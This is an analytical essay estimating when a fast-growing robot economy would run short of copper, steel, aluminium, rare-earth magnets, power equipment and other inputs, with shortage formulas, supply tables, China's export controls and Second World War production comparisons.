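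Accidents explain part of the shortfall. A mudslide in September 2025 halted most production at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines. Benchmark's *Grasberg supply shock to plunge refined copper market into deficit in 2026* estimated the loss at 591,000 tonnes by the end of 2026, more than half of what the United States mines in a year. The 20 largest mines supply 36% of the world's copper, so an accident at one of them can offset a year's growth in supply. Chile, the largest producer, has also cut its production forecasts, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026).

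ПРАЙМ also reports that mines worked at only 77% of their capacity. That implies a capacity of about 30 million tonnes a year, of which nearly 7 million is idle. Much of the idle capacity can't readily be used, because the mines have flooded tunnels, broken mills or poorer ore than their designers expected. Robots could restore some of this capacity faster than they could open new mines.

Although mining fell, the world refined 222,000 tonnes more copper than it used in those nine months, because refiners processed more scrap and demand grew slowly. The Study Group expects a larger surplus next year as new smelters open, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026). But new smelters don't add ore, so they may just compete for the same concentrate.

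Copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). By 4 December, it had fallen to about $12,050, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). The record came after traders shipped large amounts to the United States because they expected tariffs on refined copper, and had little to do with a shortage of metal. Flanagan estimates that American imports of refined copper almost doubled in 2025 and that stocks more than tripled. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes the later fall partly to doubts about how much copper AI data centres will need.

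Copper supply is projected to be tighter in the longer term. The International Energy Agency projects that existing and planned mines will fall about 25% short of demand in 2035, according to *Acid test*, an article on the agency's latest minerals report. The projected gap was 30% a year earlier, and it narrowed mostly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. These projections don't include demand from a robot economy.

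### Copper for the reference case

A humanoid needs perhaps 3 kg of copper for its motors and wiring, so 12 million would take 36,000 tonnes. A vehicle-like machine with an electric drive needs about 70 kg, or 840,000 tonnes for 12 million. The solar farms for the first year's machines would take around 190,000 tonnes.

As with steel, the industry around the machines needs more copper than the machines themselves. Rich countries have roughly 400 kg of copper in use per worker. If each robot needs a third of that, the same share as for steel, the first year's output needs about 130 kg per robot, or 1.6 million tonnes in total. If existing users kept all their copper, mine output would have to grow as follows.

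| Year | Growth of mine output | Extra yearly output (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 7% | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 12% | 3.2 |
| 2031 | 22% | 6.4 |
| 2032 | 36% | 12.8 |

Even the first of these rates is three times the average since 2000. The addition in 2031 is larger than Chile's output. By autumn 2032, the robot economy would need as much copper as the world's mines produced in 2025. This estimate, like the one for steel, is probably too high in the first years.

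Other users could give up some copper. In the United States, 42% of copper goes into buildings and 18% into transport, according to Flanagan. If the shares were the same worldwide, diverting half the copper from both uses would free almost 9 million tonnes of refined copper a year, enough until about mid-2031. Robot builders could easily outbid housebuilders, since 130 kg of copper costs about $1,600 at the December price and the parts for a humanoid cost $35,000.

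### Aluminium, scrap and the seabed

Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same cross-sectional area, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the area to match a copper one. The aluminium cable still weighs only half as much, because aluminium has less than a third of copper's density. At recent prices, its metal costs about a sixth as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and manufacturers can also use it in transformers, underground cables, car radiators and cooling equipment.

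Replacing copper is harder in motors because aluminium windings take up more room. An industrial motor wound with aluminium is about 1.3 times as large and heavy as a copper-wound motor of the same power. The extra size and weight matter little for a pump fixed to a factory floor but a good deal for a motor inside a robot's elbow. The few kilograms of copper in each humanoid are therefore the most worth keeping, and the large amounts in grids and buildings are the easiest to replace.

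Substituting aluminium for copper would move part of the problem to aluminium smelters, which would also be short of capacity in the early 2030s. Replacing the 12.8 million tonnes of copper that the robot economy would need at the end of 2031 would take about 6.4 million tonnes of aluminium and 96 TWh of electricity a year. That much aluminium is 9% of present output, so copper users would compete with robot makers for it. But smelters don't need new mines for a rare ore, and builders can put them wherever there is power.

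Copper is also easier to replace than the scarce input in the slow-growth argument. If its price rose severalfold, grid builders could switch away from it with existing technology, using different cables and larger ducts. Its elasticity of substitution is probably well above 0.3 in the uses that consume most copper, at least when engineers have a year or two to change their designs.

Scrap could help more with copper than with steel. About 30% of the American copper supply comes from scrap, but most of this is factory offcuts. Only 160,000 tonnes in 2025 came from used products, according to Flanagan. The International Energy Agency expects recycling rates for the main energy minerals combined to rise from around 10% today to nearly 20% in 2040, as reported in Xinhua's *Critical mineral demand grows strongly despite investment decline* (2026).

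Recycling copper is slow because the metal stays in buildings for decades and removing it takes a lot of labour. Cheap robots might speed this up. If a third of all the copper ever mined is lost, about 530 million tonnes remain in use. Stripping 5% of that from old buildings, idle factories and disused telephone lines would yield 27 million tonnes, enough for the whole robot economy until about the summer of 2032.

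The deep seabed is another source. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, has an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the sea floor at depths of 4 to 6 km. They contain about 230 million tonnes of copper, 270 million of nickel, 50 million of cobalt and nearly 6 billion of manganese. The nickel is almost twice the reserves on land, and the cobalt more than four times. The nodules are 1.1% copper, twice the grade of the average copper ore.

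A vehicle sucks up the nodules and a pipe carries them to a ship, with no drilling or blasting. This suits a robot economy, which could build the same ship and collector many times instead of designing a new mine for every deposit. Companies have planned for each ship to collect about 3 million tonnes of nodules a year, so producing 1 million tonnes of copper a year would take about 30 ships, and replacing Chile's output would take 160. No company had mined the seabed commercially by 2025, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not agreed on rules. Collectors would also destroy sea-floor life over large areas.

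### Magnets for 12 million humanoids

Robots depend more directly on a group of minerals that the world uses in much smaller amounts. The most important are rare earths, 17 chemically similar metals found in the same ores. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are mostly iron with about 30% rare earths and a little boron. These magnets make small motors powerful enough for a robot's joints. A few per cent of dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets from weakening when the motor gets hot.

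Industry estimates put the magnets in a humanoid at roughly 2 to 4 kg. At 3 kg each, 12 million humanoids would need

12 million × 3 kg = 36,000 tonnes of magnets

The robots would take about 14% of the world's magnet output, which is around 250,000 tonnes a year. China produces more than 90% of that output. If other users could give up all their magnets, there would be enough for the robots until autumn 2031.

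Dysprosium would run short much sooner. If it made up 3% of the magnets' mass, the same robots would need almost 1,100 tonnes a year, while world production is about 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes. Demand from the robots alone would equal world supply during 2030. Some magnet makers already halve the amount by adding dysprosium only around the edges of the metal grains, and doing the same for the robots' magnets would delay the shortage by a year.

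Dysprosium is hard to obtain because it makes up only a small share of most rare-earth ore. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2024, and reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, but most of this is cerium and lanthanum, which are far less useful. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Binder estimates that obtaining an extra tonne of it means mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths. The first 12 million humanoids would then require another 54,000 to 108,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, up to 28% of present output. Companies would have to store or throw away most of this extra material, which no mining company could afford at present prices, though a robot economy could if it needed the magnets badly enough.

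Tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), so buyers could easily cover the cost of wasteful mining. Engineers can also avoid rare earths by using ferrite magnets, which hold about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, or motors that have no permanent magnets. Both options are heavier, but pumps, machine tools and conveyor belts could use them without much trouble. A planner short of rare-earth magnets would therefore keep them for humanoids and drones.

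### Batteries and chips

The table lists the other minerals needed for humanoid robots, assuming each has a nickel-rich 2.3 kWh battery, about the size of the one in Tesla's Optimus. Output figures are for 2024, and the refining shares and amounts per robot are approximate.

| Mineral | World output (tonnes per year) | Per humanoid | Share of output for 12 million | Main refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
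| Neodymium and praseodymium | 75,000 | 0.9 kg | 14% | China, about 90% |
| Dysprosium | 2,000–3,000 | 90 g | 36–54% | China, nearly all |
| Lithium | 240,000 | 0.23 kg | 1% | China, about two thirds |
| Nickel | 3.7 million | 1.6 kg | 0.5% | Indonesia, over 40% |
| Cobalt | 290,000 | 0.2 kg | 1% | China, about 80% |
| Natural graphite | 1.6 million | 2.3 kg | 2% | China, over 90% for batteries |
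| Gallium | 760 | Under 1 g | Under 2% | China, about 99% |

Humanoid batteries would add little to demand for mined minerals for several years. A vehicle-like machine with a 60 kWh battery would need 26 times as much of each battery mineral as a humanoid. Twelve million such machines would take 30% of the world's lithium, a larger share than the magnets would take of the world's neodymium. The batteries that let the first machines run through the night would take another 6% of the lithium.

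Lithium has no good substitute in light batteries, but it is abundant. Reserves are 30 million tonnes, enough for 125 years at the present rate, and known resources are nearly four times as large. Grid batteries can be heavy, so they could use sodium or iron instead. Lithium prices more than doubled recently as demand for storage grew, according to The Tribune's *Critical mineral concerns shift from meeting demand to securing supply chains*.

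Cobalt and nickel are easier to avoid. Iron-phosphate batteries contain neither and already power a large share of electric cars, though they store less energy per kilogram. Avoiding cobalt helps because companies get nearly all of it as a by-product of copper and nickel and can't expand its production separately. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, also limits exports with a quota. Nickel matters more for stainless steel and heat-resistant alloys than for robots' batteries. Its ores get poorer quickly, since the richest tenth of resources holds only 1.7% of the known metal, compared with 15–20% for iron and zinc.

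Most lithium batteries use graphite for the negative electrode. Factories can make graphite from petroleum coke, so natural deposits don't limit the supply, but the furnaces use a lot of electricity. Gallium is used in fast, efficient power chips and some radio chips. Refineries can extract it from the liquid they use to turn bauxite into aluminium oxide, but most outside China don't. Adding the equipment would be a small project compared with opening a mine.

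For most of these minerals, refineries are a more likely obstacle than ore. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI data centres, and expects processing capacity and electrical equipment to be scarcer than the minerals in chips. Refineries, like other chemical plants, take two or three years to build, compared with 18 for a mine, but people outside China have little recent experience of running some types.

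### China's export controls

The concentration of refining in one country has already interrupted supply. In April 2025, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, car plants in several countries stopped work because they lacked magnets. In October, China announced controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery and graphite products, and foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths.

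China suspended the October controls for a year after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licence requirements remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so the element that robots would exhaust first is still controlled. Neodymium is on neither list, but magnets that contain dysprosium need a licence.

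In December 2024, China separately banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. It has also suspended these measures until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Its ban on sales to American military users still applies.

In *AI 2027*, a Chinese zone would have most of the world's magnet plants nearby, while China's export rules would bar sales to an American zone building robots partly for military purposes. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but its output is small. Stockpiling is more promising. The dysprosium for 12 million humanoids would fit into about 45 shipping containers, so a government that foresaw the need could buy several years' supply while exports were still possible.

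### The fastest growth in mining

Historical US Geological Survey statistics show how quickly mines have expanded when buyers were eager.

| Mineral and period | Yearly output, start to end (million tonnes) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 1950–1970 | 2.4 to 5.9 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Copper, 2000–2025 | 13.2 to 23 | 2.2% | 31 years |
| Rare earths, 2020–2024 | 0.24 to 0.39 | 13% | 5.7 years |
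| Indonesian nickel, 2019–2023 | 0.85 to 2.03 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Lithium, 2020–2024 | 0.083 to 0.24 | 31% | 2.6 years |

Of all the cases, Indonesia's nickel boom most resembles a special economic zone. The government banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it in Indonesia. Chinese firms then built nearly identical smelters and acid-leaching plants with their own coal power stations, and some plants opened about two years after construction began. The development badly damaged nearby forests and rivers. It helped a great deal that the ore lay in thick layers close to the surface, and few copper deposits have this advantage.

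Lithium production grew faster because Australian companies could mine known hard-rock deposits and ship the concentrate to Chinese refineries that were already expanding. Prices rose about tenfold by late 2022, then collapsed as the new mines opened. Several owners closed mines that were only a year or two old.

If copper mining could grow as fast as lithium production did, it would fall short of demand for a few months in 2029 and then supply both existing users and the robot economy until 2034. But copper mining would start from an output almost 300 times as large as lithium's in 2020. In 2031 alone, copper mines would have to add 40 times as many tonnes as lithium producers added in four years.

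## Which input would run short first

The shortage dates for inputs such as gas turbines and dysprosium rest on different assumptions about how fast supply grows and how much of it robot builders can buy, so comparing them requires a common method. The comparison is meant to identify the binding input, the one whose supply limits how fast the whole robot economy can grow at a given moment.

### A formula for the date of a shortage

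Suppose that the robot economy at first needs an amount *D* of some input per year, and that this need doubles every *T* years. World supply starts at *S* and grows by a fraction *g* each year, and robot builders can buy a share *a* of it. After *t* years, they need D × 2^(t/T) and can get a × S × (1 + g)^t. Demand overtakes supply when the two are equal, which happens after

t = ln(aS / D) / (ln 2 / T − ln(1 + g))

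years. The numerator depends on how many times over the available supply covers the first year's need. The denominator is the growth rate of demand minus the growth rate of supply. If supply can double as fast as demand, the denominator is zero and the shortage never comes. If *D* is larger than *aS*, robot builders are short from the first day.

Steel would run short after about 3.6 years, in the summer of 2032, in the heaviest version of the reference case, where 12 million vehicle-like machines consist entirely of steel. These machines need 18 million tonnes in the first year. Robot builders can buy 10% of the world output of 1,850 million tonnes, or 185 million tonnes, which is 10.3 times the need. The natural logarithm of 10.3 is 2.33. With demand doubling every year and supply growing 5% a year, the logarithm of the ratio of supply to demand falls by 0.693 − 0.049 = 0.644 a year, so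 it reaches zero after 2.33 / 0.644 = 3.6 years. Demand and the available supply would then both be about 221 million tonnes.

Faster growth in supply would delay a shortage only a little. If steel output grew 23% a year, as China's did in its best five years, steel would run short after 4.8 years instead of 3.6. The doubling time of demand matters far more. If demand doubled every six months, steel would run short after 1.7 years, and if it doubled every month, in less than three and a half months.

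### Seven inputs at two scales

The table assumes that robot builders can buy half of each input, close to the middle of the earlier estimates, in which idle plants and existing users could free about 60% of steel output, 40% of copper and a third of aluminium. Supplies of electricity and the three metals grow 5% a year, about as fast as world steel and copper output grew in their best decades. Turbine output grows 11% a year, as manufacturers plan, and magnet output grows 13%, as rare-earth mining did from 2020 to 2024. Solar panel output follows the earlier projection, which reaches 960 GW a year at the end of 2028 and grows 24% a year.

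The first scale counts only the robots. It assumes that each machine contains as much steel, aluminium and copper as an electric car, plus 3 kg of magnets, which is about right for both a car and a humanoid. The second scale adds factories, mines and power plants. It uses the earlier estimates of 8 tonnes of steel, a third of a tonne of aluminium and 130 kg of copper for each new machine, and assumes that the whole economy needs ten times as much power as the robots. A factor of ten is reasonable because steelmaking alone would use more than five times as much energy as the first year's robots. Magnet demand stays the same because the surrounding industry can use motors without rare earths.

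The electricity estimate has to be adjusted for the growth rate because the robots' demand depends on the size of the whole fleet, which is smaller relative to yearly output when growth is faster. If output doubles every year, the fleet equals 1.44 years of current output. If output doubles every month, the fleet equals only about six weeks of current output. Factories and mines use power mainly to build new machines, so their demand depends on yearly output instead.

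| Input | Yearly supply | Needed at the start | Shortage if demand doubles yearly | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots alone** | | | | | |
| Gas turbines | 83 GW | 12 GW | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 1.8 months |
| Magnets | 250,000 t | 36,000 t | 2.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.8 months |
| Copper | 23 million t | 0.84 million t | 4.1 years | 2.0 years | 3.8 months |
| Aluminium | 74 million t | 2.2 million t | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 months |
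| Solar panels | 960 GW | 48 GW | 4.8 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 months |
| Steel | 1,850 million t | 10.8 million t | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.5 months |
| Electricity | 27,700 TWh | 152 TWh | 7.0 years | 3.9 years | 10 months |
| **Robots, factories and power supply** | | | | | |
| Gas turbines | 83 GW | 120 GW | At once | At once | At once |
| Solar panels | 960 GW | 480 GW | At once | At once | At once |
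| Magnets | 250,000 t | 36,000 t | 2.2 years | 1.0 years | 1.8 months |
| Copper | 23 million t | 1.6 million t | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.9 months |
| Electricity | 27,700 TWh | 1,520 TWh | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 months |
| Aluminium | 74 million t | 4 million t | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 months |
| Steel | 1,850 million t | 96 million t | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 months |

If robots took over existing factories and needed little new industry, magnets would limit growth. Turbines would run short slightly sooner, but solar panels can replace them. At one doubling a year, half of the world's magnets would last until early 2031, and half of its dysprosium would last about three months.

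Once the robots need their own factories and mines, new power plants become the limiting input. Half of the world's turbines and solar panels would meet the demand for new power for only about seven months. The robot economy could then buy electricity from existing users. Half of the world's generation would meet its needs until mid-2032, but people seem unlikely to give up that much. A tenth would be enough only until the end of 2029.

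Copper, aluminium and steel follow within about five months of each other. Their order means little, because a factor-of-two error in any of the starting amounts would shift that material's date by more than a year. The gap between them and the power equipment is much larger than that.

Faster growth brings all the shortages closer together. If a robot economy with its own industry doubled every month, it would run short of everything in the table in just over three months. Solar panels also lose their advantage over copper for robots alone, because their 24% annual growth hardly matters over a few months.

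If growth were fast enough, new plants would take too long to build to relieve a shortage. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that construction lags matter more as growth speeds up. During the three years it takes to build a steelworks, an economy grows 8-fold if it doubles yearly, 64-fold if it doubles every six months, and 69 billion-fold if it doubles monthly. The economy could therefore double monthly only if robots could build every plant in the supply chain within weeks.

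### Buying a larger share and using less

If robot builders could buy 50% of the supply of each input instead of 10%, the copper shortage would come two and a half years later and the solar panel shortage almost three and a half years later, because the supply of panels grows faster. At 10%, robots alone would run short of panels slightly before copper, but at 50%, panels would last longer than both copper and aluminium.

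Using each metal's own estimated share instead of one half also gives the bulk metals different shortage dates. With factories and mines included, copper and aluminium would run short in the autumn of 2031 and steel about a year later. Steel would last longer because so many steelworks are idle and construction uses so much of it.

The share of turbines and magnets that a buyer could get depends on contracts and borders. Turbine makers' order books are full for years, so a new buyer could get hardly any turbines unless it bought other customers' places in the queue or a government reassigned them. An American zone that couldn't buy Chinese magnets would be short of magnets from the start.

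Substitution reduces *D* in the formula. Suppose builders replaced half of the copper in the robot economy with aluminium, using half a tonne of aluminium for each tonne of copper. The copper shortage would move from early 2032 to early 2033, and the aluminium shortage would come only two months sooner. Copper would then last longer than either steel or aluminium.

Magnet use could be cut more easily. Perhaps only a quarter of the machines that *AI 2027* counts as robots would need magnets for strong, light motors, in which case magnets would last until the summer of 2033, longer than any of the bulk metals. Power use is harder to cut, because robots can't work without electricity. Builders can choose between turbines, panels and car engines to generate it, but factories have to make all of these. Steel has no substitute that industry could produce in similar amounts.

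Even after these substitutions, an economy that builds its own industry runs short of power equipment first, then aluminium and steel, then copper, and finally magnets.

### Doubling the world's capital stock

If a robot economy with its own industry kept doubling every year, by the end of 2036 it would contain as much steel as the whole world does now. To double again, it would have to produce as many buildings, machines and power plants as the world now has, all within a year. Dividing the amount of each input now in use by its current yearly output shows how many times larger production would have to be.

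The world has roughly 35 billion tonnes of steel in use, equal to 19 years of present output, and about 1.2 billion tonnes of aluminium, equal to 16 years. The copper in use equals 23 to 35 years of mining. The magnets in use equal perhaps ten years of output, because manufacturers made most of them recently.

The power supply would take longer to build. Generating as much electricity as the world does now would require 18 years of solar panel shipments or 47 years of turbine production. If solar panels also had to replace the oil, gas and coal that people burn directly, they would require about a century of shipments at the 2025 rate. Power equipment remains the tightest constraint at this scale, at least for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Copper is the next tightest, followed by steel and aluminium, and magnets are the least tight.

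Copper and oil also approach their geological limits, copper after one to three doublings of the world's capital stock and oil after just under two. The supply of the other inputs, except dysprosium, depends on how quickly robots can build plants. Copper supply is also limited by building time until well into the 2030s, because companies already know of far more ore than the reference case would use.

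### How fast supply grew in the Second World War

Governments have sometimes forced up the growth of supply, which the formula treats as fixed. The best-documented case is American industry in the Second World War. According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), monthly munitions output rose from $500 million in 1940 to more than $5 billion in 1944. Output therefore doubled about every fourteen months, close to the rate in the reference case.

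Raw material output grew much more slowly. Moore's (1944) index of 47 commodities in the United States, published in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials*, rose by only 35% between 1939 and 1942, or about 10% a year. It had risen at almost the same rate in the first three years of the First World War. In the formula's terms, wartime planners mostly raised *a*, by moving materials from civilian goods to weapons, and raised *S* much less. A robot economy could do the same, but only until it had bought everything other users would give up.

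From 1939 to 1942, output grew about 20% a year for nonferrous metals, 18% for iron and steel, and 7% for fuels (Moore 1944, *Changes in Output of Individual Industries*). If copper, aluminium and steel output all grew 20% a year instead of 5%, the shortages for a robot economy with its own industry would come 10 to 11 months later than in the table.

Output of some materials did grow faster than in the reference case. American magnesium production rose from 3,000 tonnes in 1939 to 167,000 in 1943, doubling every eight months. In December 1941, officials planned for 22,000 tonnes a month by 1943, a target the War Production Board later called fantastically high. The industry made 19,000 tonnes in January 1944. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster and reached 753,000 long tons in 1944.

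The magnesium and synthetic rubber industries both started almost from nothing, helped by abundant raw materials. Companies could get magnesium from seawater, brine and common rock, and make synthetic rubber from petroleum or grain alcohol. Once they had built the plants, mining did not limit output. Aluminium was similar, although it depended on imported ore. Time's *More Aluminum*, published while the government was planning new smelters, listed tooling, electric power and bauxite from Surinam as possible causes of delay.

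Mines were much harder to expand. American copper mine output rose from 660,000 tonnes in 1939 to 990,000 in 1943, then fell to 701,000 in 1945, according to USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper*. Lead and zinc output each fell by about a fifth between 1942 and 1945. *Strategic Materials in World War II* (Morgan, 1983) attributes the declines to the loss of skilled miners and shortages of machinery and developed ore, which is ore already opened up for extraction. The government closed gold mines, hoping their workers would move to copper and zinc mines, and the army sent drafted miners back to work.

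Paying mines more did not solve the problem either. From 1942, the government paid them a premium for copper, lead and zinc produced above a quota, to get them to work poorer ore. By the end of 1944, 3,412 mines had quotas and the yearly premiums had reached $82 million, but according to the War Production Board, the aim by then was to maintain output rather than increase it.

The wartime record understates what robots could do in mines, because they would remove the shortage of miners and could build more machinery. Part of the fall in copper output also came from lower demand for small-arms ammunition. But robots would still have to strip rock and dig tunnels before they reached new ore, so the record still supports the distinction between materials that need only a plant and those that also need a mine.

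Fuel output also grew slowly. Morgan reports that American natural gas output rose by 31% between 1942 and 1945, and crude oil output by 23%. At the wartime rate, gas output would take almost eight years to double.

The Board's account also shows how one shortage led to the next. In 1940, the main obstacles were factory buildings and machine tools. Once companies had installed the machine tools, they could use more metal than the mills could make. When the mills caught up, manufacturers ran short of bearings, valves, small motors and crankshafts. A robot economy could go through a similar sequence of shortages, beginning with precision gearboxes for humanoids.

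Shortages also shifted from one material to another. Early in the war, lead was so plentiful that manufacturers used it in place of tin, zinc and aluminium. By the end of 1944, the government's lead stockpile had fallen from 265,000 tons to 90,000, about one month's supply, while aluminium was so abundant that half of the country's smelting capacity had closed. A planner who replaced copper with aluminium would need to build smelters in advance to avoid an aluminium shortage.

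An economy could have enough metal in total and still run short of particular products. The United States had enough steel overall in 1944, but sheet, pipe, wire and castings all ran short at times. Steelworks had to ship ingots to one another to make the best use of their rolling mills. The table lists only tonnes of crude metal, so it might not show shortages of this kind.

### Why energy is the slowest sector in Binder's model

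Utilities are the slowest of the important sectors in Binder's transition model. The table also shows power as the tightest constraint when factories and mines are included. For robots alone, though, magnets run short long before electricity, and steel lasts about as long as electricity.

Some of the difference comes from scale. Robots use little power compared with the industry that builds them. Binder's model covers that industry from the start, so it is comparable only with the lower half of the table. His sectors are also too broad to show a shortage of magnets or chips.

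A larger difference is that the formula calculates when demand passes a supply that grows at a set rate, while Binder's model calculates how fast supply could grow if a planner put robots to work on it. In his model, the planner responds to a metal shortage by building more steelworks, so the result depends on how much capital an industry needs in order to double.

At rough present-day costs, expanding electricity supply takes far more investment than expanding metal production, so energy would be slower to grow. Doubling the world's steel capacity would cost $2–3 trillion, at $1,000 to $1,500 per tonne of yearly capacity. Doubling copper mining would cost around $500 billion at $20,000 per tonne, and doubling aluminium smelting would cost even less. Building enough solar farms to double the world's electricity would cost about $13 trillion at a dollar per watt, not counting batteries.

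Binder's model doesn't account for how long mines take to open, which can be slow even when they are cheap. This weakens the argument in the interview by Moorhouse that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier, at least for the first few years, when the robot economy would depend on mines that people had started building before it existed.

Together, the two methods suggest that a robot economy doubling every year would run short of turbines and panels almost immediately, and of magnets within about two years unless it used them sparingly. Metal shortages would follow in the early 2030s if nobody had started new mines and smelters by about 2029. If work on them had started in time, copper, steel and aluminium could keep up, and the economy's growth would again depend on how fast it could add power plants.
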